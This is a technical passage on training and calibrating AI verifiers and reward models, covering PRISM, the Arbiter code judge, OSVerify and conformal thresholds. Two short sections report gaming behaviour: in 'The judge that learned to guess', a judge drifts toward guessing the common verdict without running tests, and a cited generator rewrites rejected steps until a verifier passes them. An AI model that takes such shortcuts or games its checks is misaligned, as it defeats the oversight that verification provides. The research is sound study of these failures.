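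Such a loss needs hard negatives, which are wrong steps that look right. Agrawal and colleagues create them by taking a later step from the same solution and placing it too early, which increased their training set from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000 without new human labels. The misplaced step may be true and relevant, so the verifier has to judge whether it follows from the steps before it. The verifier could also learn to reject a valid shortcut, which would be a false reject.

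### Concentrating on the hardest wrong outputs

Averaging the pairwise loss over all pairs trains for AUC, which suits best-of-2 but predicts accuracy only weakly at larger N. Suppose a correct answer scores 2, and of 1,000 wrong answers, one scores 3 and the rest score −1. The AUC for this correct answer is 99.9%, and the one misranked pair contributes only 1.5% of the pairwise loss's gradient on the correct answer's score.

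A partial-area loss focuses on such pairs. As *Large-scale Optimization of Partial AUC in a Range of False Positive Rates* (2022) explains, AUC is the average true-accept rate over all false-accept rates from 0 to 1, and partial AUC restricts that range. To train for the range from 0 to β, the developer compares correct outputs only with the highest-scoring fraction β of the wrong ones. With β = 0.001 in the example, training acts only on the harmful pair.

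Sorting every wrong output at each training step is expensive, so some methods choose weights instead. *DACTYL* (2025) writes out a version that builds on *When AUC meets DRO* (2022). For each correct output, it finds the weights p_j on the n wrong outputs that maximize

Σ p_j × loss_j − γ Σ p_j log(n × p_j)

The weights add up to 1. The first sum shifts weight towards the hardest pairs, and the second penalises unequal weights. The best weights are proportional to e^(loss_j/γ). If nine pairs have a loss of 0.05 and one has a loss of 1.3, setting γ = 0.5 gives the hard pair 58% of the weight instead of 10%. A smaller γ concentrates the weight further.

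The survey *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (2022) also describes a two-way version, which compares the highest-scoring wrong outputs with the lowest-scoring correct ones. This suits a system that needs few false accepts and few false rejects. Best-of-N can tolerate some low-scoring correct answers, so the two-way version may spend training on raising scores that don't need to be higher. It could be the better choice on hard tasks, where a set of candidates often contains only one correct answer.

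Concentrating training on the hardest wrong outputs also magnifies the effect of labelling mistakes. Suppose the reference wrongly marks 3% of 200 correct programs as wrong, alongside 800 programs that really are wrong. The six mislabelled programs are only 0.7% of all the programs labelled wrong, but a good verifier scores them highly, so they could make up 15% of the highest-scoring 5% of that group. Training would push down the scores of correct programs.

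### Matching the objective to the selection rule

The three groups of programs show how the best cap depends on the number of draws. The table gives success rates at p = 0.2 when the system submits any program accepted under each cap, and when it submits one from the highest group that occurs.

| Draws | Cap of 0.10 | Cap of 0.05 | Cap of 0.02 | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 13% | 10% | 20% |
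| 4 | 48% | 40% | 34% | 52% |
| 16 | 69% | 73% | 74% | 82% |
| No limit | 69% | 76% | 86% | 86% |

Of the three caps, the loosest does best with up to four draws, and the strictest does best with sixteen. Ranking does at least as well as any cap at every budget, because it can still submit a middle-group program when no high-group program appears. Submitting that program can do harm if a wrong submission is worse than none. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong submission, the system should submit nothing when no high-group program appears, because only 56% of middle-group programs are correct and the required precision is 80%.

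The next table matches each objective to a use. Most of the matches are inferences from the formulas, because the experiments tested the objectives in narrower settings.

| Objective | Selection rule and budget | What supports the match |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss or asymmetric reward | Submit or abstain on one candidate, with known costs and a stable p | Derived above. Deng and colleagues tested only the effect of the penalty on precision and recall |
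| Cap on false accepts | Submit the first accepted output, with many draws | Inferred from the success formula. Cotter and colleagues tested constrained training on ordinary classifiers |
| Cap on false rejects | Few draws, or experts who check accepted outputs | Nie and colleagues tested it for expert review, with a threshold. The match to few draws is inferred |
| Pairwise loss within a prompt | Best-of-N with small N | Exact for N = 2. Agrawal and colleagues tested a version for single steps |
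| Partial-area loss within a prompt | Best-of-N with large N | Inferred from the ROC results. *When AUC meets DRO* tested the loss on images and molecules |

In a partial-area loss, β should shrink as N grows. With 16 draws at p = 0.2, about 13 candidates are wrong, and the highest-scoring one typically falls in the top 7% of wrong outputs, so a β near 0.1 would cover most of the wrong outputs likely to be selected. At N = 1,000, β would have to be near 0.001, and training would face the same shortage of labelled high-scoring answers as direct measurement.

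A system can also use one training objective for ranking candidates and another for deciding when to abstain. For example, a verifier trained with a pairwise loss could score the programs, and a second verifier, trained with weighted cross-entropy, could decide whether to submit the top-scoring one. The second verifier should train on top-scoring programs rather than random ones, because the wrong programs that reach it are those that the first verifier scored too high.

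## Experiments that trained verifiers to make fewer errors of one kind

Raising a verifier's threshold lowers its false-accept rate but raises its false-reject rate. Training that lowers one error rate and raises the other may only have done the equivalent of moving the threshold. To test this, one can adjust the thresholds so that one error rate is the same before and after training, and then compare the other.

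Many experiments report only one pair of error rates for each verifier, but even one pair limits what a threshold could have achieved. Suppose the untrained verifier has rates t₀ and f₀ and a concave ROC curve. At a stricter threshold with false-accept rate f, its true-accept rate lies between

t₀ × f/f₀ and t₀ − (f₀ − f) × (1 − t₀)/(1 − f₀)

The lower limit is what the verifier would achieve by rejecting some of its accepted outputs at random. The upper limit lies on the straight line from (1, 1) through the known point, extended to the left, because a concave curve can't rise above that line. If a trained verifier is above the upper limit, no threshold on the untrained one could have matched it. If it is between the limits, the rates alone aren't enough to tell whether a threshold could have matched it.

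### PRISM: training on pairs of steps

Agrawal and colleagues developed a training method called PRISM to make process reward models accept fewer wrong steps. They attribute these false accepts partly to the PRM800K dataset, which has more correct steps than wrong ones, so PRISM pairs each correct step with a wrong one during training.

Most of the wrong steps are the misplaced ones described earlier. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, stating the final root is a wrong step if it comes before the simplifications that lead to it. Agrawal and colleagues preferred misplaced steps to steps borrowed from other problems, which are too easy to reject, and to edited versions of correct steps, which can contain traces of the editing that a verifier learns to spot.

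Agrawal and colleagues also ordered the pairs by difficulty. The verifier scores both steps between 0 and 1, and the difference is the margin. Training starts with pairs whose margin exceeds 0.5 and moves in stages to those with margins between 0.1 and 0.2. They dropped pairs in which the wrong step scores higher, which they considered too hard to learn from reliably. Their training sets contain 12,000 pairs without misplaced steps and 132,000 with them. Some of the dropped pairs may be mislabelled, such as a misplaced step that is really a valid shortcut. But scoring a wrong step above a correct one is the mistake that makes best-of-N fail, so the filter removes some of the most relevant examples.

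The starting point was Qwen-PRM-7B. The table gives error rates on the single steps of PRMBench.

| Training | False accepts | False rejects | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 69.3% | 4.3% | 1.38 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 1.52 |
| The same, ordered by difficulty | 60.6% | 7.2% | 1.53 |
| Cross-entropy, enlarged data | 67.0% | 6.0% | 1.40 |
| PRISM: pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, ordered | 47.1% | 12.7% | 1.85 |

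The pairwise loss and the misplaced steps seem to work only together. The enlarged data lowered false accepts by 2.3 percentage points with cross-entropy, and the pairwise loss lowered them by 8.2 on the small set. Ordering by difficulty added half a point on the small set. The table has no run on the enlarged set without this ordering, so its effect there is unknown.

Among the types of error in PRMBench, the verifier trained on misplaced steps improved most on circular reasoning, where its score rose from 55.0 to 66.0. The misplaced steps may explain this, since a verifier that has learned to detect steps that come too early should also be good at detecting when a solution relies on something it has not yet shown.

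The reported precision implies that PRMBench has about six correct steps for every wrong one. PRISM therefore rejected about 2,900 more wrong steps than the original verifier, but also about 6,800 more correct ones. Precision still rose, from 89.4% to 91.9%, because wrong steps had been a small part of what the original verifier accepted.

### Whether PRISM improved the trade-off

By the limits above, the original verifier could accept between 65% and 93% of correct steps at PRISM's false-accept rate of 47.1%. PRISM accepts 87%. This is much better than random rejection, but a stricter threshold on the original verifier might have done as well.

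The training stages look like such a threshold change. In one run, false accepts fell from 65.6% to 62.4%, 56.6% and 49.0% over four stages, while false rejects rose from 5.4% to 6.3%, 8.2% and 11.0%. The points for these stages, the original verifier and the final PRISM model all lie close to a single concave curve. In a second process reward model, ReasonEval-7B, false accepts also fell, from 78.8% to 61.7%, while false rejects rose from 4.2% to 13.6%.

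One reason to suspect such a shift is that a pairwise loss lets training lower all scores together. Correct and incorrect steps would then both fall below PRMBench's fixed threshold more often.

Agrawal and colleagues give better evidence in a plot that varies the threshold for both verifiers. They report that PRISM has the better combination of error rates across thresholds. This is the right comparison, but they don't state how large the difference is when the verifiers are matched on one error rate. Their supporting proof adds little, because it assumes that pairwise training, compared with cross-entropy, raises the score of every correct step by some amount and lowers the score of every wrong step by the same amount. A better ROC curve follows directly from that assumption. But such a shift would also reduce both errors at a fixed threshold, and in the table the pairwise runs make more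 false rejects than the cross-entropy run.

PRISM's trade-off was worse on ProcessBench, where the verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. On problems from OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, PRISM found the error in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but correctly passed only 72.6% of sound ones, down from 85.5%. (These figures assume that a "true positive" in the published table means an error found, the reading that fits a stricter verifier.) The combined score fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench but rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K. On OlympiadBench, PRISM gained only 0.3 percentage points on flawed solutions for each point it lost on sound ones, compared with a drop of 2.6 points in false accepts for each extra point of false rejects on PRMBench.

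Training on hard negatives doesn't have to increase false rejects. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to check translations of word problems into formal logic. A wrong translation can lead a logic solver to the same verdict as the right one, and then running the solver doesn't reveal the error. They made 732 wrong translations of this kind by making small edits to correct ones, such as changing "greater than" to "less than". They used the solver to confirm that each edited version was not equivalent to the original, so the labels were exact, unlike the labels for misplaced steps.

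After further training on these examples, the verifier's false-accept rate fell from 20.8% to 18.8% and its false-reject rate from 6.4% to 5.2%, as calculated from the precision and recall that Singh and colleagues report. These changes represent only 5 of 260 wrong translations and 8 of 690 correct ones, so they could be due to chance. Still, the added examples cut the share of correct translations in the training data from 73% to 57%, which alone should have made the verifier stricter and increased false rejects. The verifier also became much better at ranking translations in other styles of logic. Its AUC on one set rose from 0.82 to 0.96, although the errors in those tests came from edits similar to those it had trained on.

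### What PRISM changed in selection

When a system only compares scores, moving the threshold doesn't change which output it selects. An improvement in selection can therefore show that a verifier ranks outputs better, which error rates at one threshold can't show. Agrawal and colleagues tested PRISM in best-of-N and in guided search, where the system repeatedly extends the partial solutions that the verifier scores highest. They used problems from MATH-500, AIME 2024 (a high-school mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench.

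PRISM outperformed the original verifier in every plotted setting. The reported improvements were up to 33% for best-of-N and 22% for guided search, but the paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. The gains were especially large when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the solutions. The verifier belongs to the Qwen family, so Llama's solutions probably differ more from those the verifier was trained on. The MATH-500 results are based on only 100 problems, so a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

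In these experiments, "best-of-N" means that the system groups solutions by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and submits the answer with the highest total. Five solutions that share one answer and score 0.5 each therefore beat two that share another and score 0.9 each. The theorem covers a different rule, in which the system submits a top-scoring output.

Under this rule the precision ceiling no longer applies, and false rejects can cause errors that drawing more samples won't fix. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions reach the correct answer and 30% reach the same wrong one. With a pass-or-fail verifier and many samples, the correct answer wins if 0.2t > 0.3f, or t/f > 1.5. If whole solutions passed at the rates in the table, the original verifier, with a ratio of 1.38, would select the wrong answer, and PRISM, with a ratio of 1.85, would select the correct one. But if PRISM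 had also lowered t to 0.6, its ratio would be 1.27 and the wrong answer would win.

Weighted voting also makes the experiment a weaker test of ranking, because the result depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If one answer has five solutions scored 0.8 and another has four scored 0.9, the first wins by 4.0 to 3.6. Squaring every score keeps the solutions in the same order, but the second answer then wins by 3.24 to 3.20. Some of PRISM's gain could therefore come from spreading the scores further apart, which a developer could do without training. The experiment did not test this by comparing PRISM with the original verifier using rescaled scores. This is less of a concern for guided search, which uses the order of the scores to choose which partial solutions to extend.

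Agrawal and colleagues also used each verifier as the reward for training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Benchmark | Original verifier as reward | PRISM as reward |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| AIME | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Olympiad | 5.0% | 4.0% |

The model trained with PRISM did much better on GSM8K but slightly worse on Minerva and Olympiad, two of the harder sets. The Minerva difference is a single problem if the test used the usual 272, so neither decline proves harm, but the results show that the benefit didn't carry over to every kind of problem. Each benchmark has only one reported score. Without the model's accuracy before training, it isn't clear whether the original verifier helped the model less than PRISM did or made it worse.

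### A penalty for accepting wrong programs

Deng and colleagues directly tested a penalty on false accepts with Arbiter, their code judge described earlier, which runs its own tests. They worried about false accepts because Arbiter also guides revision. If a system revises a program until the judge accepts it, a false accept ends the revision while the program is still faulty.

The researchers trained two versions of the verifier that differed only in the penalty L for accepting a wrong program, 0 in one and 0.5 in the other. Their trainer subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the earlier warning that group-relative training can cancel such a penalty doesn't apply.

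The harder part of their test set has 630 programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, 210 correct and 420 wrong. After 80 training steps, the penalty had raised precision from 77.8% to 81.0% and lowered recall from 76.7% to 62.9%. These percentages imply that the judge accepted 161 correct programs and 46 wrong ones without the penalty, and 132 correct and 31 wrong with it. The penalty therefore reduced false accepts by 15, or about a third, but added 29 false rejects. The 3-point rise in precision understates the drop in false accepts because the judge also accepted fewer correct programs.

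On the easier programs, the penalty removed the two remaining false accepts and added five false rejects. The table gives the rates on the hard programs and also includes the untrained judge and the final version of Arbiter.

| Judge | False accepts | False rejects | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the same tools | 21% | 39% | 2.9 |
| 80 steps, no penalty | 11% | 23% | 7.0 |
| 80 steps, penalty of 0.5 | 7.4% | 37% | 8.5 |
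| Final Arbiter, trained for longer, no penalty | 6.7% | 33% | 10 |

Training as a whole clearly improved the trade-off, because the final judge makes fewer errors of both kinds than the untrained one. The penalty's contribution is less clear. The penalized judge accepted 63% of correct programs, and the unpenalized judge could have accepted between 52% and 76% under a stricter rule that gave the same false-accept rate. There is also some doubt that the penalty reduced false accepts at all. If the two test results are treated as independent samples, false accepts fell by 1.8 standard errors and false rejects rose by 3.1. Each setting had only one training run.

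Arbiter returns only a verdict, not a score, but a developer could still make it stricter by calling it several times and accepting a program only if every call accepts it. If the unpenalized judge's errors were independent between calls, two calls would lower its false-accept rate from 11% to 1.2% while still accepting 59% of correct programs, which is far better than one call to the penalized judge. In practice, errors repeat between calls, so the improvement would be smaller. Deng and colleagues didn't compare the penalty with this alternative.

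Further training helped more than the penalty did. The final Arbiter has lower rates of both errors than the penalized version, although its reward didn't single out false accepts. A penalized judge trained for as long might have done even better, but Deng and colleagues didn't train one. They say their two runs show the direction of the trade-off, but not that either setting is best for every use.

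The right setting depends on how many programs the system can draw. If the rates at 80 steps held on a task with p = 0.2, the penalty would lower success from 43% to 38% with four programs. The penalized judge would start to do better at 11 programs, and with 16 it would succeed 65% of the time, compared with 63% without the penalty.

Final Arbiter performed well as a selector. Choosing at random among 64 programs per problem from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 66.2% of LiveCodeBench problems. One Arbiter call per program raised this to 82.6% and eight calls to 84.6%, while a perfect selector would have reached 86.3%. Arbiter accepted 3.6% of that model's wrong programs and rejected 11.2% of its correct ones. For a stronger Qwen3 model, the false accept rate rose to 6.3% and the false reject rate barely changed. That fits the audits in which stronger generators wrote wrong programs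 that were harder to catch. Deng and colleagues don't report selection with the untrained judge, so it is unclear how much of this success came from training and how much from the ability to run tests.

### The judge that learned to guess

The easiest way for a verifier to avoid false accepts is to reject everything. In the run where Deng and colleagues rewarded the judge only for correct verdicts, it seems to have drifted towards doing that. Most of the programs it judged in training were wrong, and the share of attempts in which it ran no tests grew from 45% to more than 70%.

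In this case the labels were right and the reward matched the stated goal. But the judge could earn most of the reward by guessing the more common verdict, which took less work than examining the program. A threshold or a penalty would change only which verdict the judge guessed.

The full training, which gave little reward for a rejection without a failing input, changed how the judge reached its rejections. On the hard set, the judge proposed a failing input for 70% of the wrong programs before training and 92% afterwards. Of the legal inputs it proposed, the share that broke the program also rose, from 73% to 87%. Arbiter's false accepts therefore fell because it found more real faults, which a stricter threshold on the untrained judge could not have achieved.

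This method is harder to apply to false rejects. One failing input proves that a program is wrong, but passing tests doesn't prove that it is right, so a judge can get the full reward for accepting a correct program without examining it. The final version of the judge still rejected about a third of the correct programs on the hard set.

### Few false rejects, with experts checking the rest

Nie and colleagues instead cap false rejects, because a false reject may lose a discovery. An expert checks whatever the verifier accepts, so a false accept only takes up the expert's time.

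The cost of false accepts follows from the review formula given earlier, 1 + (1 − p)f/(pt), which counts expert reviews per valid solution found. Suppose one solution in a hundred is valid (p = 0.01) and the verifier rejects 5% of valid solutions (t = 0.95). If it rejects 38.4% of invalid ones, then f = 0.616 and

reviews = 1 + 99 × 0.616/0.95 ≈ 65

If the verifier rejects 89.6% of invalid solutions, f is 0.104 and the number falls to about 12. With no verifier it would be 100. False rejects hardly affect this number. Eliminating them when f is 0.104 would lower it only from 11.8 to 11.3, so the purpose of the cap is to avoid losing valid solutions.

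Their verifier, OSVerify, consists of a proposer that searches the solution for possible errors and a validator that examines each proposed error separately. The proposer reads the whole solution, then two parts of it, then the parts of those parts. It always has the full text available, so that a step doesn't look unjustified because its justification appears elsewhere. It may list many doubtful errors, since the validator will check them.

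The validator decides whether each proposed error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It judges each error 16 times, and the error's score is the share of "serious" verdicts. The solution's score is the highest score among its proposed errors, and OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold.

Taking the highest score makes false rejects more likely as the number of proposed errors grows. On one benchmark, the proposer listed an average of 3.4 errors per solution. If a valid solution received that many and the validator's mistakes were independent, the validator could wrongly confirm each proposed error at most 1.5% of the time without pushing the false-reject rate above 5%. The proposer also limits OSVerify, which can rightly reject an invalid solution only if the proposer finds a serious error in it.

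To support the split, Nie and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b had an AUC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. The two figures come from different tasks, though, and a stronger model supplied the labels for the second, so the comparison of complete verifiers is more informative.

### Training the validator

Nie and colleagues trained only the validator, on 1,687 proposed errors. Of these, 903 came from valid solutions, where no proposed error can be serious, and 784 came from invalid solutions. An error from an invalid solution was labeled serious if an untrained validator, given the reference answer, classified it as serious in at least three of five attempts. During training, the validator did not have the reference answer and received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

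Screening the errors reported in invalid solutions increased the rejection rate for those solutions by 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Some errors reported in an invalid solution may not be real, and without screening the validator learned to treat them all as serious.

The main test used three sets of mathematical proofs. Putnam100 has problems from an undergraduate competition, Hard2Verify has competition problems with solutions by language models, and FirstProof-Eval has research problems. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each verifier rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The figure in brackets is the share it rejected while rejecting no valid ones. The first row is a majority-style check in which gpt-oss-120b judges the whole solution 16 times, and a threshold on the number of rejections determines the verdict.

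| Verifier | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on the whole solution | 38.4% (0%) | 69.2% (60.9%) | 35.9% (29.5%) |
| OSVerify, untrained | 70.4% (0%) | 84.7% (83.2%) | 58.0% (50.4%) |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6% (85.8%) | 83.2% (82.4%) | 62.3% (57.8%) |

Every comparison caps false rejects at the same level, so the differences can't come from a change of threshold alone. This makes the design stronger than PRISM's table, which gives error rates at only one threshold. Splitting the work improved the trade-off between false accepts and false rejects on all three sets. Training improved it further on Putnam100 and modestly on FirstProof-Eval, but slightly worsened it on Hard2Verify.

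Nie and colleagues attribute the Hard2Verify result to the limit set by the proposer. The untrained validator already confirmed nearly every serious error it was shown, so improving the validator could help only a little.

Who wrote the solutions may also matter. In Putnam100, the valid solutions are official ones, while language models wrote all the invalid ones. If the Putnam training examples have the same split, the validator could have learned to trust the style of official solutions. That habit would be useless on Hard2Verify, where language models wrote every solution, and training didn't help there. The experiment doesn't rule this out, so the modest gain on FirstProof-Eval, where people wrote only 17 of the 94 solutions, is better evidence of real improvement than the large gain on Putnam100.

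### What an untrained verifier could do

Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 didn't improve the whole-solution check. Its rejection rate stayed at about 40% on Putnam100 and about 36% on FirstProof-Eval. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a solution, but they don't help if it rejects some valid solutions as often as invalid ones.

An untrained OSVerify can come closer to the trained one than it does in the table. Nie and colleagues also compared the methods at equal computing budgets, choosing the best number of subdivisions and votes for each. At about 128,000 tokens per solution and a cap of 5%, the untrained version rejected 50 of the 58 invalid Putnam100 solutions (86.2%) and the trained one rejected 55 (94.8%). That gap is about 9 points, compared with 19 in the table. On FirstProof-Eval, the trained version also needed less computation,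 reaching a rejection rate of 58% with just over a quarter of the tokens that the untrained version used.

The figures for very low false-reject rates depend on a handful of valid solutions. Putnam100 has 50 of them, Hard2Verify 37 and FirstProof-Eval 35, so a cap of 5% permits two mistaken rejections on the first and one on each of the others. The untrained OSVerify scores 0% on Putnam100 with no false rejects because even the strictest evidence it could demand, a unanimous vote, would still have rejected a valid solution. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same solutions they report, which favours every method with a threshold to adjust. (A smaller test with thresholds set on separate Putnam solutions also favoured the untrained OSVerify over votes on the whole solution.)

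Labels matter just as much when there are so few valid solutions. In Hard2Verify, 42 solutions were originally labelled valid, but Nie and colleagues found faults in five and relabelled them invalid, with confirmation from a human expert. Under the old labels, a verifier that rightly rejected all five would have had a false-reject rate of at least 12% and exceeded the cap.

The research problems are closest to the intended use, and the reduction in reviews is smaller there. If one solution in a hundred were valid, then at the FirstProof-Eval rates, finding each valid solution would take about 68 reviews with whole-solution votes, 45 with the untrained OSVerify and 40 with the trained validator. Most of the reduction comes from searching for errors and validating them in separate steps.

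Nie and colleagues then used OSVerify with stronger commercial models on current research. It found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions held after revision. Combined with a problem-solving agent, OSVerify also helped prove three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a large project connecting number theory with other areas of mathematics. These cases show that the method finds real errors in difficult work, but they don't provide a false-reject rate, which would require counting the valid proofs it rejected.

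## Guarantees: thresholds from held-out data and learning with a mistake budget

A developer has to set a verifier's threshold before deploying it, using held-out outputs with known labels. The error rate on those outputs can be lower than the true rate by chance. If the true false-accept rate is 5%, there is a 12% chance that at most 2 of 100 held-out wrong programs pass.

### A threshold from ranked scores

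A simple rule turns held-out examples into a cap on one error rate, with a stated confidence. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, use it to limit false alarms in a detector of tampered images, but it works for any score. To cap the false-accept rate at α, the developer collects n wrong outputs, ranks their scores from lowest to highest, and accepts a new output only if it scores above the kth one. The rule picks the smallest k for which

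sum from i = k to n of C(n, i) × (1 − α)^i × α^(n − i) ≤ δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from n, and δ is the chance of failure the developer will tolerate.

This works because the cap fails only if the kth held-out score lies below the score that exactly a share α of all wrong outputs exceed. That requires at least k of the n examples to lie below that point. Each example does so with probability 1 − α, so the sum is the probability of failure. Tied scores can only make this probability smaller. The argument holds for any score distribution and any verifier quality. To cap false rejects instead, the developer ranks correct outputs and counts from the other end of the ranking.

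The strictest possible threshold is the highest score among the n wrong examples, and its false-accept rate exceeds the cap α with probability (1 − α)^n. For a 5% cap at 90% confidence, 0.95^n must be at most 0.1, which takes 45 wrong examples. A 1% cap at the same confidence takes 230. With fewer examples, no threshold taken from the ranked scores can give the guarantee.

More wrong examples allow a less strict threshold. With 45, the threshold must reject all of them, and the true false-accept rate averages about 2%, well under the 5% cap. With 1,000, the threshold can let 40 pass, and the rate averages about 4%, so the verifier can accept more correct outputs under the same cap.

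These numbers are far smaller than the 77,000 wrong examples that Rigollet and Tong's formula required for a 5% cap, because their guarantee has to cover every classifier that training might produce. Here the verifier is already fixed and only the threshold is left to choose, so the held-out examples must not be used to train the verifier.

Wan and Yang's detector also has a second check, and it raises an alarm only if both checks agree. The second check can only remove alarms, so the cap on false alarms holds without recalibration, no matter how the two checks are related. A developer could likewise require a second verifier to accept each output. This would preserve the cap on false accepts but cause more false rejects.

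The examples must be independent draws, so 45 wrong programs for the same task don't count as 45 independent examples. One wrong program from each of 45 tasks would meet this requirement, but the cap then applies to the average over tasks. A verifier could meet it while accepting every wrong program on one task in twenty, which resembles the uneven errors in the audits.

### The rule applied to OSVerify

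Nie and colleagues tested the rule with OSVerify, their verifier that proposes errors and then validates each one. To cap false rejects, they calibrated on 100 valid solutions to Putnam problems, none of which appeared in the test set. They compared the untrained OSVerify with a check that judges the whole solution 16 times, and used 90% confidence for both.

| Cap on false rejects | Verifier | Valid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions rejected |
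|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Votes on the whole solution | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 |
| 10% | Votes on the whole solution | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 |

For the 5% cap, the rule gives k = 99, so at most one of the 100 calibration solutions may score above the threshold. The whole-solution check gave at least two of them 16 out of 16 votes for rejection, so the threshold had to be 16. No solution can score higher than that, so the check accepted everything. This kept false rejects under the cap but made the verifier useless, because a cap on false rejects does not limit false accepts.

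OSVerify rejected 78% of invalid solutions, and its measured false-reject rate of 4% was within the cap. The test included only 50 valid solutions, so it is weak evidence that the true rate is within the cap. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be two or fewer false rejects 11% of the time. The valid solutions were also official ones written by people. A system that screens proofs by language models would need to calibrate on valid proofs by language models, and there may not be 45 of those for research problems.

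### Conformal methods and the error each one bounds

The ranking rule gives 90% confidence in a particular threshold. Conformal methods can give a weaker guarantee with fewer examples. Suppose a developer has 19 wrong outputs and a new wrong output arrives from the same source. The new output is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when they are ranked by score, so it has a 5% chance of outscoring the other 19. If the developer accepts only outputs that score higher than all 19, the false-accept rate will be 5% on average across the sets of 19 that could have been drawn. But the true rate for the particular set drawn has a 38% chance (0.95^19) of exceeding 5%.

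Both of these methods bound f, so precision can still be low when correct outputs are scarce. Conformal selection instead bounds the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. It takes a batch of m new outputs and n held-out outputs, some correct and some wrong. At each possible threshold, it counts the wrong held-out outputs that pass, W, and the new outputs that pass, A, and estimates

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = (1 + W)/(n + 1) × m/A

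It then uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate stays within the limit. Suppose 19 wrong programs among 999 held-out ones pass at some threshold. In a batch of 500 new programs, about 500 × 20/1,000 = 10 wrong ones should pass. If 100 of the new programs pass, the estimated share of wrong ones among them is 10%.

| Method | Held-out outputs | What it bounds | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
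| Ranking rule on wrong outputs | Wrong only | False-accept rate | Holds with chosen confidence for the threshold in use |
| Ranking rule on correct outputs | Correct only | False-reject rate | Holds with chosen confidence for the threshold in use |
| Conformal ranking | Wrong only | False-accept rate | Holds on average over calibration sets |
| Conformal selection | Both | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | Holds on average over calibration sets and batches |

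Conformal selection limits the expected share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is usually what a user cares about. But it requires new outputs to be correct about as often as the held-out ones, and to have similar scores. If a new batch is harder, the threshold partly adjusts, because fewer outputs pass, which raises the estimated share of accepted outputs that are wrong and forces a stricter threshold.

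### A limit per output is not a limit per task

All of these methods treat each output separately, but a system that draws many candidates gives the verifier many chances to be wrong on the same task. Suppose f is 0.01 and all 100 candidates for a hard task are wrong. If the verifier's errors are independent, it accepts at least one candidate with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To hold this chance to 5%, f has to be about 0.0005. That value is low enough even if the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one false accept can't exceed 100 × f.

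The difference matters most on tasks that the generator can't solve. With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the verifier will probably accept at least one wrong candidate out of 100. But it also accepts about 18 correct ones, so a randomly chosen accepted candidate is wrong only about 4% of the time. On an unsolvable task, every accepted candidate is wrong, so the only right result is to submit nothing.

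Capping f at about 0.0005 with 90% confidence takes roughly 4,500 independent wrong outputs. A developer can instead calibrate on whole tasks. For each of 45 tasks, the system draws 100 candidates, and the developer records the highest score that any wrong candidate received. The developer then sets the threshold at the highest of these 45 scores. By the same argument as before, the developer can be 90% confident that a new task has at most a 5% chance of producing a wrong candidate above the threshold. Only the tasks have to be independent, so near-duplicate candidates within a task do not weaken the guarantee.

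This method also uses about 4,500 candidates, but most need no label because the developer can check each task's candidates from the highest score down and stop at the first wrong one. The resulting threshold may be so strict that it rejects most correct candidates, so the method suits systems where submitting a wrong answer is much worse than submitting nothing.

### When the generator changes

A calibrated threshold loses its guarantee when the generator changes, because the new wrong outputs come from a different distribution than the held-out ones. The effect on the false-accept rate depends on how their scores shift. If the scores of wrong outputs are normally distributed and rise by one standard deviation, a false-accept rate of 5% becomes 26%, and a rate of 1% becomes 9%. The audits found changes of this size and larger between weak and strong generators.

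Recalibration can deal with a one-off change, such as a new model release. Continual change is harder, and the verifier itself can cause it. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that learns which step the verifier rejected, rewrites that step and resubmits, repeating this until a solution passes. The rewritten solutions are a different population from the ones used for calibration. Guarantees for this situation have to hold for any sequence of outputs, including one that reacts to the verifier.

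### Thresholds that adjust during use

Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, adjust thresholds while the system runs. They assume the system can consult an oracle, an expensive source of correct verdicts. Each cheap verifier has two thresholds. It accepts answers that score above the upper one, rejects those at or below the lower one, and sends the rest to the oracle.

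The system also sends a small random share of accepted and rejected answers to the oracle, since otherwise it could not detect its mistakes there. Suppose the target is a false-accept rate of 20% of wrong answers. When the oracle finds an answer wrong, the system raises the upper threshold by 0.8 of a step if the verifier had accepted the answer and lowers it by 0.2 of a step if it had not. These changes balance when the verifier accepts one wrong answer in five. If the system checks only one accepted answer in ten, each of those checks counts ten times. The system adjusts the lower threshold by the same procedure, using correct answers and a separate target for false rejects.

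A second mechanism picks a verifier at random for each answer, gradually favouring those whose scores agree with the oracle at low cost. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, over a long run, the mechanism's average loss, which combines cost and disagreement with the oracle, approaches or falls below that of the best single verifier.

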